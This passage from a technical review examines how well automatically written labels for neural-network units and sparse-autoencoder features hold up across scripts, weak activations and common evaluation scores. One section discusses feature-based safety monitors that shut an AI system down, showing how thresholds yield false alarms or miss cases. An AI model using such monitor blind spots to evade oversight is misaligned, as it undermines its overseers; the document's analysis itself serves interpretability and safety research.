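*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether labels still hold when the language or script changes but the meaning doesn't. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without loss.

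Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Google's Gemma 3 27B. The test used SAE features that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and that had a Neuronpedia label describing a topic or meaning. If the label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it was inactive on them.

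| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version, a gap that can't be predicted from the label. Misses were most common in the written forms that are probably rarest in the model's training data, though Karne estimated their rarity from general web statistics.

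The gap between Serbian and the other two languages is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Karne chose features that were active on an English and a Russian version of each sentence. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, where the Cyrillic miss rate was 1.35 times the Latin rate in layer 53. A miss doesn't prove that the model lost the meaning, since a more general feature may have been active instead.

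The results were similar when Karne included features whose labels described surface form, and when a different language model wrote the labels. The problem therefore seems to lie mainly in the features, which cover less than the concept, though the labels are inaccurate because they omit this limit.

Some features still work on data unlike the data they were learned from. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet features learned from text alone also responded to images of the same concepts, but describes this evidence as very preliminary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a feature can accurately detect a concept that was absent from the SAE's training data, yet cover only part of it.

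### What a second dataset can establish

A label can be useful even if it holds only for some inputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations apply only to images like those in the probe dataset, and Karne suggests reading a label as a claim about the inputs the model has seen most. On this view, "questions about the meaning of songs" correctly describes the Quora questions that activate neuron 221 most strongly, as long as the label mentions Quora.

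A label based on a probe dataset is useful to someone who will apply it to the same kind of data. It is less helpful for safety monitoring, where the most concerning inputs may look nothing like the probe dataset. *Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly argues that interpretability can give confidence in a model's safety only if the analysis also holds on unfamiliar data.

Even for a single kind of data, the probe dataset has to be large enough. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* calculates how far a measured score can be from its true value when the $n$ inputs are a random sample. If there are $|C|$ candidate concepts, then with probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the accuracy measured for every one of them is within

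$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. For IoU, $n$ counts only the inputs on which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.02 for 10,000 such inputs but 0.23 for 100. This is a worst-case bound, so typical errors are smaller, but a rare concept can easily win or lose by luck.

As a practical check, the paper also proposes drawing 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, labeling the unit on each, and reporting the smallest set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. On a ResNet-50, network dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect. But resampling never adds a new kind of image, so the unit could be labeled "crosswalk" all 100 times if the original dataset had no window blinds. The guarantee that the set contains the right label also assumes that this label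 was among the candidates.

Separately collected datasets are a harder test. A label that fails on one of them can't be right as an unqualified description of the unit, but passing is evidence only that the label holds across the ways those datasets differ. The four corpora in the BERT study differ in genre but are mostly in English, so a label that held on all four could still fail in Serbian.

Disagreement between datasets can also be hard to interpret, since ADE20K and Pascal differ in their vocabulary, how common each concept is and how the photographs look. Karne's comparison of the two Serbian scripts is easier to interpret because the wording stays the same and only the alphabet changes.

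## Whether labels hold for weaker activations

A label may not fit most of the inputs that activate a unit, even in the dataset used to produce the label. Exemplars and the masks in network dissection come from the unit's strongest activations, which are often a small share of all its activations.

### One unit, five labels

Researchers concentrated on the strongest activations partly because every additional range of activations needs its own slow search for a logical formula. La Rosa and colleagues found a way to estimate the highest IoU a formula could reach without computing its exact overlap. This cut the number of formulas they had to score from about 40,000 per unit to about 130, and let them label a unit's whole range of activations. They call the method Clustered Compositional Explanations.

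The method collects all of a unit's nonzero activations on the probe dataset and uses k-means clustering to split them into five ranges of similar values. For each range, it looks for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU. The researchers preferred clusters to percentiles because a percentile boundary can split the activations for a single concept, such as cars. When they tried ten and fifteen ranges, most of the labels were repeats.

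The table shows results for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Activations in this layer can't be negative. The column for unspecialized labels, explained below, covers 128 random units, and the other columns are averages.

| Range | Units with an unspecialized label | Label specificity | Label sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 93% | 54% | 34% | 0.27 |
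| 2 | 37% | 49% | 18% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1% | 33% | 16% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 15% | 0.10 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0% | 22% | 18% | 0.09 |

The weakest range has the highest specificity and IoU, but its labels are the least informative. Most are lists of colors, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which cover so many pixels that almost any mask would overlap them well. The same few lists recurred across many units, so La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks and got labels of this kind in every range. The search seems to return these labels when activations are random, so the researchers call a range unspecialized if it gets one.

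An unspecialized label means only that the search found nothing better among the dataset's concepts. The unit may still respond to something the dataset lacks, as does the channel that responds to vertical rails.

In a DenseNet-161 layer where activations can be negative, 95% of units were unspecialized in the middle range, which contains the values near zero. Only 5% were unspecialized in the most negative range, the same share as in the most positive. Vague labels therefore go with activations near zero, and strongly negative activations can be as specific as strongly positive ones. A label written from the highest-ranked inputs leaves out the inputs with negative activations.

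In layers without negative values, labels grew more specific as activation rose, which La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization. Weak activations corresponded to general concepts such as "building" and "sky", and strong ones to particular objects. For example, one unit responded to streets in more specific settings as its activation rose. Within an image, weaker activations tended to surround the object that caused the strongest ones.

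That layout suggests a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. The last layer's activation maps are much coarser than the images, and enlarging them fills the space between a peak and its surroundings with intermediate values. A channel that responded only to windmills would then have weaker activations on the sky around each windmill, so "sky" could become the label for a lower range. The lower ranges probably also cover more of each image, and larger masks tend to match concepts that occupy larger areas.

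The researchers also hid everything in each image except the labeled concepts and compared the unit's activations with those on the full image. The average similarity was 0.64 out of 1 in the weakest range and 0.58 in the strongest. This is poor evidence for the labels in the weakest range, since hiding everything except three common colors still leaves much of the image visible.

La Rosa and colleagues also read the labels of 128 units and judged that about 85% of the units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas had reported 31% when they looked only at the strongest activations. One unit's labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgments are subjective and that the 85% figure is only an indication.

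Much of the increase from 31% to 85% comes from checking more labels per unit. La Rosa explains that the count ignores the default color labels, which leaves about 3.7 labels per unit on average. If each of these had an independent 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, about 75% of units would have at least one mixed label. So we can't conclude from the 85% that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones, though a label for the top range probably gives a complete description of only a small minority of units.

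### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

Text allows more exact tests, because a program can recognize some concepts without annotators. Arabic script has its own characters, so Bricken and colleagues could check every token on which their Arabic-script feature was active. The feature's specificity is 81% on average, but it is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5.

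The label is therefore wrong for three-quarters of the feature's weakest activations. But only 0.13% of all tokens are Arabic, so a token that weakly activates the feature is still about 190 times more likely than a random token to be Arabic. Weak activations can be good evidence for a concept even when the concept is absent from most of them.

The researchers also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting weights, and it too had a feature for Arabic script. At low activations, the second model's feature was more specific than the original, which suggests that some of the original feature's weak activations arose by chance during training.

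The DNA feature shows the same pattern as the Arabic one. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences, but many examples with weaker activations failed the automatic test for DNA. This test misses sequences with spaces, punctuation or gaps, so it probably understates how often the label is right.

Most concepts have no such test, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* used a language model as the judge. The paper examined a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", one of a few chosen because their meanings seemed straightforward. Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (the label cleanly describes the highlighted words). The strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge. The grades fell as activation weakened, and the weaker examples included similar bridges, other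 monuments and tourist attractions.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Huben objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". The median activation in the published chart appears to get a grade of 0, so the feature is typically irrelevant to the bridge when it is active. Huben estimates that the name fits fewer than 10% of activations.

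Huben also criticizes how Anthropic displays examples. Its feature browser groups them into evenly spaced intervals of activation, so an interval that contains 0.4% of the activations can take up as much space as one that contains most of them. Huben suggests printing each interval's share of activations next to it.

The 10% is an estimate by eye that relies on a language model's grades. The true share could be quite different, but Huben's argument holds for any share well below half. The argument does not apply equally to every feature, since the Arabic-script label fits most of the tokens that activate its feature.

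*Scaling Monosemanticity* had already discussed the low grades of weak activations. It treated these grades as a minor concern because the strongest activations affect the model's behavior most and rounding weak activations to zero does little harm. It also suggested that weak activations may reflect low confidence or related ideas.

### How much weak activations affect the output

The argument that strong activations matter most is strongest for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, because a feature's effect on that model's output is roughly proportional to its activation. They say that in larger models the same conclusion relies on conjectures and rough arguments, and is certain only for sufficiently small activations.

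Even with exact proportionality, many weak activations can outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens:

- On 100 tokens, its activation averages 70% of its maximum, and 98 of these tokens fit the label.
- On the other 900, it averages 10% of its maximum, and 45 of these tokens fit the label.

The label fits 143 of the 1,000 tokens, or 14%. Weighting each token by its activation raises the label's share to 46%. The weighted share is a fairer measure of the feature's effect, but over half of that effect still comes from tokens that don't fit the label.

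Bricken and colleagues made this kind of weighted comparison for the Arabic-script feature and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text. They took the method from a 2020 study by Cammarata and colleagues of curve detectors, which are units in an image network that respond to curved edges. Cammarata and colleagues checked the label over the whole range of activations. A commenter on Huben's post proposes the same weighting for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

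La Rosa and colleagues tested more directly whether an image network uses its weaker activations. They masked all activations within one range in the last layer before the classifier and counted how many of the network's predictions changed.

| Masked activations | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |
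| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

La Rosa concludes that networks use a unit's activations of every size. That is reasonable for each range as a whole, but the ranges contain very different numbers of activations. In the weakest range, the search returns the same labels as it does for random activations, so the labels should overlap the unit's active positions about as often as chance predicts. If so, the range covers roughly 34% of all positions, which is the labels' average sensitivity.

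Masking about a third of all positions changed fewer predictions than masking 0.5% of them. By this rough estimate, a single position in the top 0.5% matters about 90 times as much as one in the weakest range. This supports Anthropic's claim about individual activations. But the activations in the middle ranges together affected the network's predictions almost as much as the strongest ones. A control that masked equally many activations at random would show how much of these effects comes from general damage to the network.

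Activation strength is a much worse guide to a feature's effect on the output when comparing different features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one prompt asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that most affected the answer, "Sacramento", but they ranked 97th and 70th by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

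This doesn't contradict the claim about a single feature, since the California feature may have been close to its own maximum. But it means someone who reads only the labels of the most active features can miss the ones that matter. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without much increase in the SAE's reconstruction error. This claim is harder to assess because the paper gives no figures. We would expect a small increase even if the model used the weak activations, because the error depends on squared differences. Ignoring interactions between features, removing an activation at a tenth of the maximum adds only a hundredth as much error as removing one at the maximum.

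A better test is whether the model still predicts text as well after the rounding. The commenter on Huben's post, who had worked with Huben before, says that removing small activations does some harm, but less than removing large ones. The commenter gives no figures either.

Huben suggests ignoring a feature unless its activation is above about half of its maximum. The label would then be more accurate, but it would describe only part of the feature. Huben also asks how many tokens have any feature above such a threshold. If few do, this approach would leave most of the text unexplained.

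### What weak activations have in common

If weak activations reflect low confidence, a concept should be present more often as activation rises, as with Arabic script. If they reflect related ideas, weak examples should resemble strong ones in meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions some that do, such as a feature for transit infrastructure like tunnels and bridges that is weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through. The researchers also mention less favorable explanations for weak activations, including interference between features, flaws in the SAE and slightly wrong labels.

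Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether excerpts that weakly activate a feature have anything in common. They sorted each feature's activations into deciles by strength. A person or language model then saw four excerpts from one decile and one excerpt that did not activate the feature, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

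The researchers took the test themselves. They were right 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time in the highest activation deciles. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles.

This is good evidence that weak activations are not just noise. It doesn't show that the usual label fits them, because all four excerpts came from the same decile and could share a theme that is absent from the strongest examples.

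Paulo and Belrose ran a version in which all five excerpts activated the feature, and the model had to pick the one from a different activation decile. If a feature only detected whether one concept was present, its deciles would look alike and accuracy would be close to the 20% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time when it saw four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, but only about 13% of the time when it saw one strong example among weak ones.

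A plausible reason for the 13% is that the strong example looks like the clearest case of whatever the five examples have in common, so the model picks a vaguer one instead. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most features detect a single concept that is either present or absent. Paulo and Belrose also didn't find clear evidence of features that measure how much of something is present. For such features, a strong example among weak ones should be as easy to spot as a weak example among strong ones.

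These tests used SmolLM2, a very small language model, with SAEs that keep only the 32 most active features on each token. These SAEs already discard many of the weakest activations, much as Anthropic's rounding would. Lower deciles were still harder to interpret, so discarding the weakest activations probably only reduces the problem.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the strength of an activation can show which of several concepts is present. Suppose a unit has activations around 2 on sports news articles and around 6 on business news articles. Labeling it from its strongest examples would give "business", which is wrong for about half of these articles. But anyone who knows both ranges can use the activation alone to tell the two topics apart.

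To measure this, they compared the distributions of a unit's activations on $k$ different concepts:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar f) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution for concept $i$, $\bar f$ is the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none overlap. For four news topics in Gemma 2 2B, the average $D$ was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. For emotions, the averages were 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45.

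Part of the SAEs' advantage may come from one scoring rule, which gives a unit a score of 1 if all of its activations belong to a single concept. This can easily happen by chance when a feature is active on only a few inputs. The score also compares only the concepts in one dataset, so a unit that separates four news topics perfectly may still respond to many other things.

### Monitoring, steering and removal

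How much the weaker activations matter in practice depends on what someone does with the label. Huben's example of a risky use is a monitor that shuts down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature is active too often. The feature in the earlier calculation, which was active on 1,000 tokens, shows the difficulty:

| The monitor raises an alarm when | Alarms | Correct | False | Active tokens that fit the label but raise no alarm |
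|---|---|---|---|---|
| the feature is active at all | 1,000 | 143 | 857 | 0 |
| the feature is strongly active | 100 | 98 | 2 | 45 |

With the lower threshold, 86% of alarms are false. The higher threshold removes almost all false alarms but misses 31% of the active tokens that fit the label. Both thresholds also miss every instance of the concept where the feature is inactive. Tian and colleagues found eight features with auto-interpretability scores above 0.9 that activated on none of the new texts written to resemble their examples, though the way the texts were written may explain three of these cases.

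Steering avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The 900 weak activations in the example above would not affect such an experiment, so its success is no evidence that the label fits weak activations. Huben accepts that a feature can be useful for steering even if its name describes only a small share of its activations.

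Switching a feature off is riskier than turning it up because it also removes the feature's weak activations. The commenter on Huben's post expects the model to lose some abilities if it uses those activations for other purposes. The commenter also cites counterevidence from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where pushing the code-error feature to a strongly negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have had without the bug. This shows the intended effect in one case, but not whether other abilities suffered.

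Fereidouni and colleagues tested a more careful kind of removal. Their method estimates how likely it is that an activation $x$ comes from the unwanted concept $c$, assuming that all concepts are equally common, and reduces the activation accordingly:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \bigl(1 - p(c \mid x)\bigr)\,x$$

If an activation almost always indicates $c$, it drops to nearly zero. Activations typical of other concepts barely change, and those far outside the usual range for $c$ stay as they are because there is too little data to estimate their meaning.

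The researchers measured how much a model's accuracy fell on the unwanted concept compared with other concepts. Partly suppressing the relevant units usually did better on this measure than setting them to zero. Of all the methods, the researchers' own damaged the model's ability to predict text the least.

This supports the idea that a unit's activations can mean different things at different strengths. It isn't conclusive, because one of the other successful methods reduces all of a unit's activations by the same proportion. Some of the benefit may therefore come from intervening more gently.

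### Writing labels for the whole range

The simplest remedy is to show the labeler weaker examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model write each label from up to ten of the feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its nonzero activations. A different language model then tests the label on up to 50 active examples from all four quarters, taken from separate articles, and 50 inactive ones. A label that fits only the strongest quarter should do badly on this test.

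A wider choice of examples doesn't guarantee a better label, and it lowered the scores for Bills and colleagues. If a neuron's weak activations have little in common with its strong ones, a single label will either be vague enough to cover everything or precise but limited to part of the range. La Rosa and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by labeling each of five activation ranges separately, but readers then have to keep track of five labels per unit.

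*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares ways of explaining SAE features in vision models. A language model receives either a feature's most activating images alone or those images plus the least activating ones, then predicts which of two new images activates the feature more. The test covers 1,000 features, with five image pairs each. An SAE feature is inactive on most images, so the least activating ones probably show what does not activate it. They can help rule out overly broad labels, but images from the middle of the activation range would be more useful for learning what the feature's weaker activations mean.

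## Why common scores miss wrong labels

Researchers mostly rely on scores to tell better labels from worse ones. But a label that is far too broad, or that misses half of what a unit responds to, can still score nearly as well as the correct one.

### An audit of 300 high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues audited GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They considered only labels with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.8, which covered about 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons. Bills and colleagues had said that, according to GPT-4, labels that score this high account for most of a neuron's strongest activations.

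The researchers drew 300 of these neurons at random and tested each label's sensitivity and specificity. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each one. To measure specificity, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 is unreliable on spelling, so they used a program for labels about the form of a word.

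On average, label sensitivity was 64% and label specificity was 50%. The neurons were therefore inactive on about a third of the examples that fit their labels, and half of their activations fell outside the label. The average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56. F1 is closely related to IoU:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{specificity} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

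An F1 of 0.56 corresponds to an IoU of 0.39. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the average F1 was zero, so the labels contain information about their neurons.

The original scores of these 300 neurons were all between 0.8 and 1, and their correlation with F1 was about −0.1. Among these highest-scoring labels, then, a higher score was no sign of a better label. The score may still be useful across all neurons, because such a narrow range can hide a moderate relationship.

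The specificity figure may make the labels look somewhat worse than they are, because the audit counted any activation above zero. A neuron's weak activation on an unrelated word counted against its label as much as a strong one.

Some of the errors suggest what the neurons actually respond to. One neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it was about as active on words such as "drastic" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues found at least six such cases involving antonyms among 100 labels they read. Another neuron, labeled "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended to be inactive on weekdays without "on" before them. In most errors of this kind, the neuron was active on a different but coherent concept that was less closely related to the label, as one would expect if the neuron is polysemantic.

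The researchers also tested whether several neurons with similar labels would detect a concept better than one neuron. They trained a simple classifier to detect a label's concept from the activations of the 16 neurons whose labels were closest to that label, and F1 rose to 0.73. But a classifier using 16 random neurons from one layer reached 0.69, so the labels helped only a little in finding the right neurons.

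In the researchers' intervention test, choosing neurons by their labels worked little better than choosing them at random. The test covered common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together account for 27% of all the labels. For each concept, the researchers used tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve, such as naming a country's capital, and 256 pairs of prompts. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect.

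### Why five random excerpts are not enough

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. The original score used ten excerpts, five from the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random, a method called top-and-random sampling.

Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The mistake can only show up if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the probability of this is

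$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If "2001" appears in 0.1% of excerpts, the probability that the sample includes it is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the wrong label can score as well as the right one. A researcher would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including at least one with "2001". The audit avoids this problem by drawing its examples from the label. About half of them would contain "2001", and the label's sensitivity would be about 50%.

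Top-and-random sampling is better at catching labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds equally to "2000" and "2001", and the two are equally common, at least one of its five strongest excerpts will contain "2001" about 97% of the time. A label that mentions only "2000" would then lose points. But if the neuron responds more weakly to "2001", the strongest excerpts may all contain "2000", and the random ones will rarely reveal the omission.

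### Testing the scores with deliberately bad labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves. They showed that 18 measures, covering the evaluations in 19 earlier studies, can all be written as

$$\text{score} = s(a, c).$$

Here $a$ is the list of the unit's activations on the probe dataset, and $c$ is the list that marks where the concept is present. The studies use different functions $s$ and different probe datasets. They also differ in who or what supplies the marks, and in whether the marks apply to whole inputs, tokens or pixels. With this notation, we can change $c$ while keeping everything else the same.

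The Missing Labels Test removes each of the concept's marks with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds marks to random inputs until there are about twice as many marks, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score only had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

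They ran the tests on image and language models, using units in hidden and final layers and directions trained to detect a concept. They also tested simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows results for the real units.

| Score | What it measures | Fell when marks were halved | Fell when marks were doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely the activations follow the concept | 99% | 100% |
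| Cosine similarity | The same, without first subtracting the averages | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | Label sensitivity, averaged over different cut-offs for calling the concept present | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | Label specificity and sensitivity combined | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | Overlap divided by union | 94% | 100% |
| Label specificity | Share of activations that fit the label | 99% | 0% |
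| Label sensitivity | Share of the concept's occurrences that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | How often an active input fits the concept better than an inactive one | 95% | 59% |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which unit and concept agree | 24% | 70% |
| Top-and-random correlation | Correlation on 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones | 88% | 60% |

Only the first five scores passed every version of the tests. Label specificity never fell when the researchers doubled the marks, because adding marks can't make an activation fit the label less. For the same reason, it doesn't fall when a unit that responds to pets is given the overly broad label "animal".

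Ordinary correlation passed easily, but top-and-random correlation failed for the same reason as with "2001". If the extra marks cover 0.1% of all inputs, a sample of 25 random inputs includes at least one of them only 2.5% of the time. The other inputs scored are those with the strongest activations, so the score behaves much like label specificity.

The result for the measure MILAN uses to choose descriptions was inconclusive. Oikarinen and colleagues think the measure fails the Extra Labels Test when its penalty for descriptions that fit many inputs has too little weight.

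### What rare concepts do to a score

Most of the failures happen because the concept is rare. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the inputs that contain a concept, so the right label gets a perfect 1 on every measure. A label that is twice as broad fits all of these inputs and an equal number of others. The table shows the broader label's scores on 10,000 inputs.

| Score of the label that is twice as broad | Unit active on 2,000 inputs | Unit active on 10 inputs |
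|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.9995 |
| Label specificity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In both columns, half of the inputs that fit the label don't activate the unit. But in the second column, accuracy and AUC barely change, because they also count the 9,980 inputs where the label doesn't apply and the unit is inactive. F1 and IoU exclude these inputs, so they stay the same however rare the concept is.

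Some scores have the same problem with labels that are too narrow. One common measure is the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the label minus its average activation on all others. Suppose the unit's activation is 1 on ten of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest, and the label covers only five of those ten. The average is 1 on those five and about 0.0005 on the other 9,995, so the label scores about 0.9995, compared with 1 for the right label.

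This matters most for SAE features, because training pushes them to be inactive on nearly every input. Yet Oikarinen and colleagues list *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* among the studies that used top-and-random sampling with rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations, not their size. With the same sampling, rank correlation did worse than ordinary correlation on the Missing Labels Test and about as badly on the Extra Labels Test.

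Real labels don't usually go wrong by covering a random set of extra inputs, so the researchers repeated the Extra Labels Test with actual broader categories instead of random additions. The results were essentially the same.

### Units whose function is known

Another way to test a score is to use units whose correct label is known. In the last layer of an image classifier, for example, each unit stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of unit and candidate label, then measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means every correct pairing scored higher than every incorrect one, and guessing gives a result near 0.

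| Score | Average result on units with known functions |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Label sensitivity | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Label specificity | 0.67 |
| Top-and-random correlation | 0.66 |
| Top-and-random rank correlation | 0.34 |

F1 and IoU share a row because they always rank labels in the same order. The researchers think correlation did better because it uses the full range of activations, whereas F1 and IoU need an activation threshold, and no single threshold suits every unit.

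Top-and-random correlation did about as badly as label specificity. Some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.66 is probably due to sample size, because ordinary correlation uses the whole dataset and top-and-random correlation uses 50 inputs. But researchers adopted top-and-random sampling so they could use small samples, so the comparison fairly reflects how they use the two scores in practice.

Label sensitivity did nearly as well as F1 here, although it fails the Missing Labels Test. It probably did well because most incorrect candidates in this experiment were different concepts rather than narrower versions of the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that final-layer units may differ systematically from hidden ones, so they put less weight on this ranking than on the first two tests.

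A good score must pass those tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it changes when the same constant is added to all of a unit's activations, even though the unit still responds to the same things. IoU also passes both, but it favors concepts that cover about as many pixels as the unit's mask. No score can make up for a probe dataset that lacks the inputs on which a label would fail.

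### Features that miss similar text

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the unit has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose object that scores based on labels make these two cases hard to separate. Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by testing SAE features without labels. About 6% of the features with high auto-interpretability scores failed to activate on at least half of the new texts resembling their examples.

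For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short excerpts from 2 million tokens. Ten came from the feature's strongest activations, and the other five were drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. They gave these excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. Adding an automatically written label to the prompt in early trials made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general, the error that top-and-random scores tend to miss.

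To check whether the language model's texts fit the feature they were written for, people rated 102 texts against a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. For comparison, the researchers included 16 texts written for other features, and the raters judged all of them unrelated or only weakly related.

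This is strong evidence that the features miss text people would expect them to cover. The auto-interpretability score doesn't identify which features do this, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24 across 2,061 features.

The study may understate the problem. It excluded features that appeared too rarely for it to collect 15 excerpts, or that often stopped activating when their excerpts were shortened. This removed about four in five of the 10,000 features sampled, and the remaining ones were probably simpler than average.

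Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. In SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries, and it held among features that were active about equally often. However, the exclusions removed more features from the larger dictionaries, so the remaining features are not perfectly comparable across sizes.

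A plausible cause is absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on some inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for mathematics may stop activating on algebra once the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra. The mathematics feature's strongest examples would still all be about mathematics, so its label and score could stay the same.

Paulo and colleagues found the opposite trend in the usual scores, which were higher for features from larger SAEs. Choosing an SAE by these scores alone could therefore yield features that fit their examples better but fail to activate on more of the text their labels describe.

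### Asking people about more than the strongest images

Human ratings have the same problem when raters see only the images that activate a unit most strongly. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses raters to estimate the correlation between a unit's activations and its label across all images. This paper is the final version of the crowdsourcing study described earlier, and it revises the cost from $0.72 to $2.16 per unit and label.

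A random sample would mostly contain images without the concept. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to guess where the concept appears. Four in five images were more likely to enter the sample the more they were expected to contribute to the correlation, and the rest came from a uniform draw. The estimate then corrects for this:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\;\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

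Here $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde c_i$ are the activation and the rating for image $x_i$, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of drawing the image is $q$, and $p$ is its probability under uniform sampling. An image that was 50 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts one-fiftieth as much. Top-and-random scores lack this correction.

The other difficulty is that the raters were wrong about 23% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, one rater with this error rate would correctly mark 77 of them but also wrongly mark about 2,280 others. The researchers had three people rate each image and combined their answers with SigLIP's prediction to estimate how likely the concept is to be present. Together, the two improvements cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 40.

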